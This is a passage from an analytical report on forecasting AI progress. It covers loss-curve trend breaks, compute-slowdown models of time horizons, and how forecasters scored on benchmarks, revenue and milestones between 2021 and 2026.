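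The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the break is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI's test sample contains only code, and the company admits that it is small. If newer models had trained on more code of a similar style, their loss on the sample could fall much faster than their loss on other text.

| Explanation | What forecasters should see if it is correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI resumed delayed pretraining | The loss falls quickly until OpenAI catches up, then more slowly |
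| OpenAI found better methods | Newer models have a lower loss at the same training compute |
| AI agents sped up the research | Other companies with similar agents speed up too, and the pace lasts |
| The test sample is misleading | The break disappears on other text |

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods. OpenAI has not published such a chart.

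If OpenAI was only catching up, neither slope is a good basis for a long forecast. The loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, and by about another 0.12 from then until mid-November. The average over the whole period is close to 0.05 a year, twice the old rate and a third of the new one.

Anthropic's data provide a partial test. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat.

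This is roughly what we would expect if much of OpenAI's break came from catching up after a pause. It also makes a pure artefact less likely, since Anthropic used different test data. But OpenAI's catching up can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, so better methods or help from AI probably contributed. Because the test data differ, the two companies' slopes aren't directly comparable.

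### Why broader measures show no break

If models suddenly became much better at predicting text, their capabilities should also improve faster. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own MCI. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens (the text they write while working on a problem). A model that reasons better over many steps can score much higher even if it barely improves at predicting text.

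OpenAI's history fits this idea. GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their ECI capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica. That 22-point gap is slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later. Kaplan likewise found that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities while barely changing the loss. In 2024 and 2025, then, most of OpenAI's gains came from training that the loss doesn't measure. Pretraining sped up in 2026, and if the gains from reasoning slowed meanwhile, total progress could have continued at the same rate.

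METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Alternatively, the effect may not have shown up yet. Developers may need months to make full use of a better base model, and the broad indexes may have too few hard tests to show the improvement. If capabilities accelerate in 2027 without a further change in the loss, a delay would become the more likely explanation.

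In early 2026, the ECI showed no change in speed, while the losses of OpenAI's models suggested a sevenfold speed-up. The ECI is the better guide to what models can do now. The losses might give earlier warning of what models will do after further training, but a few months of data isn't enough to judge how reliable that warning is.

### What if compute slows down?

A trend can also break downwards. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much time horizons would slow if developers' compute grew more slowly. The model assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. On a log scale, this gives:

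growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the number of times the time horizon doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The model also assumes that efficiency grows in proportion to the compute available for experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's compute, everything on the right side of the equation grows in proportion to total research compute, and so does the time horizon.

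If a developer's compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, its growth rate on a log scale would halve. A time horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14 months. A milestone four doublings away would arrive 28 months late, and a milestone eight doublings away would arrive 56 months late.

The researchers applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models would reach a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80% chance seven years later than the simple trend implies, because more of the growth needed would happen after the slowdown.

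The main evidence for the model is that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. But any two series that grow at constant rates have a constant ratio between those rates, whether or not one causes the other. So the researchers also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same and only the compute changes. A straight line on log scales, with one slope for all the models and tests, explained 91% of the variation. Adjusting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between parameters and training text raised this to 95%.

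This evidence reasonably supports a link between compute and time horizons, but not the full forecast. The comparison covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other tests. Gains also levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that continued, the delays would be longer than forecast.

The model could also be too pessimistic, since it leaves out the chance that AI agents will find better methods without many more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference if growth in their number slows along with growth in compute, but it shortens the predicted delay if developers keep hiring.

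The speed-up since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model, under which time horizons should accelerate only if compute grows faster. Horizons have doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, but a single growth rate of 5x a year fits training compute since 2020. Either γ rose when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, or some of the speed-up came from the choice of tasks. If γ can change, a forecast based on its past value could be too high or too low even if the compute projection is correct.

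### What it takes to call a break

Forecasters could reasonably treat the 2024 change as real and the later loss break as unproven. By late 2026, there were more than two years of data on the 2024 change, three measures agreed on it, and the arrival of reasoning models was a likely cause. The loss break had nine months of data, appeared clearly in only one series, and had at least four possible causes.

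Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when the measures overlap. The time horizon, the ECI and the mathematics index all test many of the same models, mostly on problems with answers that a program can check. Todd notes that METR's results closely track Anthropic's version of the ECI. Together, the three measures provide closer to one and a half independent measures' worth of evidence than three. A break in the trend would be much more convincing if it also appeared in work that isn't scored automatically, or in a third company's losses on ordinary prose.

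A known cause can make up for some missing data. For processor clock speeds, engineers could calculate the conflict with power limits from a single set of tables. But the cause has to predict something besides the break it was meant to explain. "AI is speeding up research" fits almost any acceleration after the fact. A claim that OpenAI was clearing a two-year backlog is more useful because it implies that loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

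Forecasters who can't wait for better evidence can choose a rate based on how far ahead they are forecasting. Epoch AI's separate line for reasoning models gave the best forecasts six months ahead, so the recent rate is a sensible default for the coming year. The test didn't measure errors more than 12 months ahead. For a five-year forecast, it would be safer to extend both the fast and the slow rate and give each a probability, because a single averaged line would hide how far the two forecasts diverge.

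## How have forecasters of AI progress scored?

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast AI progress and later checked the answers. Most forecasters underestimated progress, especially on math tests and in AI companies' revenue. But they overestimated progress on one well-known programming test, and experts surveyed in 2016 were about right on average. Some of the scoring made underestimates easier to find than overestimates.

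### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The third benchmark tests how well AI recognises videos, and the fourth tests how well it recognises images altered to fool it. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question, giving a probability distribution for each June from 2022 to 2025.

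*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters in a contest underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI improved somewhat faster than forecast on videos and somewhat slower on altered images.

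Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which explains some of the overconfidence but not all of it. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Google published the 50.3% MATH score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record had been about 7%, so a day earlier the same forecast would have been nearly twice the actual score.

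Extending the trend in MATH scores would not have helped. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who created MATH found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and expected real progress to require better algorithms. The history of other tests might have helped more, since a forecaster who knew of earlier rapid gains could have given a much wider range for MATH. One reader of Steinhardt's post noted that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

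Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023, which turned out to be 69.6% and 86.4%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, and that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were accurate on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was at one point 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

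### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of training costs were much too low, also included questions about benchmarks, energy and weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities participants assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

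| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Well-calibrated forecasters should, on average, give about a 50% chance to progress being at least as fast as it turns out to be. Both groups averaged well below that, with superforecasters lower than the other group.

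By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, about as much as in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. The superforecasters expected 32 times the actual amount and the experts 60 times.

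In all these cases, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual participants, whether experts or superforecasters, did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median showed no clear advantage over trend extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had raised the possibility that AI experts would not beat simple extrapolation five years before the tournament, citing a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It also suggested that AI experts might do better because technical progress is often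 regular.

The algorithms' success is weak evidence of how well they would forecast fast-growing technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Predicting no change is hard to beat on such questions but would have failed badly on MATH.

### The 2025 survey of 421 people

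At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began a survey of forecasts for 2025. Most of the 421 participants came from its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such a group seems more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems scored so that human experts get 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best AI scored 1.13. The table covers the other four benchmarks. Its last two columns use odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed, because a gain of ten percentage points means more at 85% than at 45%.

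| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise in odds | Actual rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 2.1x | 2.2x |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 4.6x | 8.2x |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 3.0x | 8.5x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.9x | 1.7x |

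Forecasters expected the ratio of solved to unsolved problems on SWE-bench to nearly triple, but it rose by two-thirds, a bigger miss than the small difference in percentage points suggests. Some had argued that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. Both points were reasonable, and Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Flawed questions are an unlikely explanation, since they probably make up only 5% to 10% of the test.

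On Cybench, some participants expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on the test might also be good at cyberattacks. Others seem not to have extended the existing trend.

The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been nearly $22 billion. The outdated starting figure could therefore explain about half of the error on a log scale.

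The other half came from the growth rate. Many of the participants who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, doubling about every five months.

Participants also overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only around 0.6%. Participants who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later.

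### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Sarma and colleagues note that surveying the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise, which is hard when each survey has new participants.

In December 2025 the panel's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each but three different problems between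 them, so the jump in ability was probably smaller than the jump in scores.

The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, later checked his own forecasts and other people's. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

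In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seems on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

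Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions. In a larger survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem of that kind until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

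People disagreed just as widely about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver guessed 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen guessed one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute has since found that several AI systems probably match superforecasters on its benchmark, so Cowen's guess was much closer.

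Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that, when growth is steady on a log scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A forecaster who doesn't know which of two trends will hold can reasonably predict growth halfway between them. If the old doubling time was seven months and the new one is four, the old trend gives about 6-fold growth over 18 months and the new one about 23-fold. A forecast halfway between them on a log scale is 12-fold, which is too high or too low by a factor of about two, depending on which trend continues. But if most forecasters hedge this way, they will miss in the same direction, which will look like a shared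 bias.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

### How AI 2027 compared with reality

AI progress was slower on most measures than in the prominent forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The forecast described month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated the pace of real events relative to the scenario. If something expected to take six months took eight, for example, the pace would be 75%.

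They put the overall pace in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's when averaging by category, and 75% when averaging the individual predictions. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The grade for time horizons was 66% or 104%, depending on whether they used the curve they originally published, which contained an error, or the one their model implied. By August 2026, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

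A pace of 80% means that an event the scenario placed a year ahead took 15 months. That is accurate compared with the other exercises. Kokotajlo and colleagues should have expected the dates in AI 2027 to be somewhat early, because they chose 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI and their median dates were later.

Lifland and his colleagues were assessing their own work, though they have also reported results that reflected badly on their forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's own estimate was very uncertain,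 so it is less certain that the scenario is ahead of schedule on this measure than that it is behind on the others.

### Were experts right in 2016?

The best evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI comes from a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by June 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. The only one outside the experts' 90% intervals was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI still couldn't do.

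Planned Obsolescence notes that AI progressed more slowly than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. These errors cancelled out, so the experts were right on average. Their long-range forecasts have done worse since Alexander graded them. They expected that AI would not prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal until 2066, but according to Todd, it had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

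Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with 740 researchers. By June 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than they expected and none later, but none could have been late yet because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024. Still, eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, and ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away. They also expected AI to beat the best poker players in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

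Alexander suggests that experts answer partly by choosing a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but possible. If so, they would give roughly the same number whenever someone asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later, halfway between not moving at all and staying the same number of years away. The researchers' dates also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 their median was 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2138 for machines that outperform people in every occupation. Some of the 2016 survey's accuracy was therefore probably luck.

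### Overconfidence on all sides

People can be overconfident without leaning towards fast or slow progress. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, asked readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He couldn't grade the answers yet, but he could already show that many of the intervals were too narrow (Carlini, 2025). On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so far apart that at most half of them could contain the true result, compared with about 90% if the readers had been well calibrated.

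Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and those who thought it was a fad. Widening everyone's ranges would therefore improve their forecasts, however AI develops.

### How the choice of questions affects the score

Forecasters can look too cautious or wildly optimistic depending on which questions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By September 2026, four of the five predictions it had settled had failed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions get more attention, so such a list will contain many that expect progress too soon.

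Benchmarks have the opposite problem. Researchers usually build a new one because existing models do badly on it, which leaves much more room for scores to rise than to fall. Developers then work to improve their results. A forecaster who underestimates this effort will repeatedly predict scores that are too low. Steinhardt's contest partly fits this explanation, because progress was slowest on altered images, which were less central to what companies were trying to build.

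Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. In October 2026, Todd could already show that 32% on FrontierMath was too low for the end of the year, but a forecast that was too high could not yet have been proved wrong. He says himself that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The tournament's question about the Mathematical Olympiad had the same problem, because it asked for a year and resolved only when AI succeeded. The AI Digest survey avoided the problem by using the same deadline for every question, and its forecasts erred in both directions.

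The four missed benchmarks are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because several wrong forecasts may reflect a single surprise. If the four questions were unrelated, a well-calibrated forecaster would give the outcomes an average probability of 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did on AI, only about one time in a thousand. If the same cause decided all four answers, this would happen about one time in ten. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the chances are about one in 25 if the questions were unrelated and one in four if they shared a cause. The true chances lie in between, because one better language model can raise the record on all the tests at once.

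### Benchmarks that stop at 100%

A benchmark score can't keep a constant doubling time. AI scored 6.9% on MATH in 2021, and four doublings would take that score to 110%. Todd's advice to think in multiples works while scores are low but fails once they pass 50%.

Odds have no such ceiling, so forecasters can extend them instead. On FrontierMath, this works well or badly depending on which of two starting points, only weeks apart, they choose. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by 34. Another year of the same growth would give 96% at the end of 2026, close to the 94% that AI had reached by September. But OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% in December 2024. From that score, the odds rose only 2.2-fold in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would give 60%.

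The AI Digest participants forecast FrontierMath accurately, but those who answered after o3 appeared had to predict a much smaller gain than the full rise from 2%. The group therefore deserves less credit than if everyone had answered before o3.

### Forecasts of quantities that can keep doubling

Most of the evidence that people underestimate AI progress comes from benchmarks and milestones, which have no constant doubling time. Those results may reflect something about AI or the tests, but they can't show whether people misjudge exponential growth. Only a few of the scored questions were about quantities that can grow or shrink by a constant factor for many years.

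| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the LEAP panel | 3 hours | Reached in April |
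| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | Tournament superforecasters | $4.50 a kilogram | $7.50 a kilogram |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | Tournament superforecasters | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasts were too low for AI and too optimistic for climate technology, so these cases don't show a general tendency to underestimate exponential change. There are also only six cases, and they aren't independent, since three concern the revenue of mostly the same companies.

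The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey show most clearly how people reasoned. Many participants named a growth factor and multiplied by it, which is the correct method. Their forecasts were wrong because they started from an old figure and chose too small a growth factor. Exponential growth bias would not produce either error. Green hydrogen and carbon capture had hardly any established trend to extend, so participants had to judge whether rapid growth was about to begin.

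Even people who followed the data closely found it difficult to choose a growth rate. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts in mid-January 2026. By early March, her forecast of the 50% time horizon for the end of the year already looked clearly too low, as she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to four in April, which raises the expected growth over a year from 4.5-fold to 8-fold.
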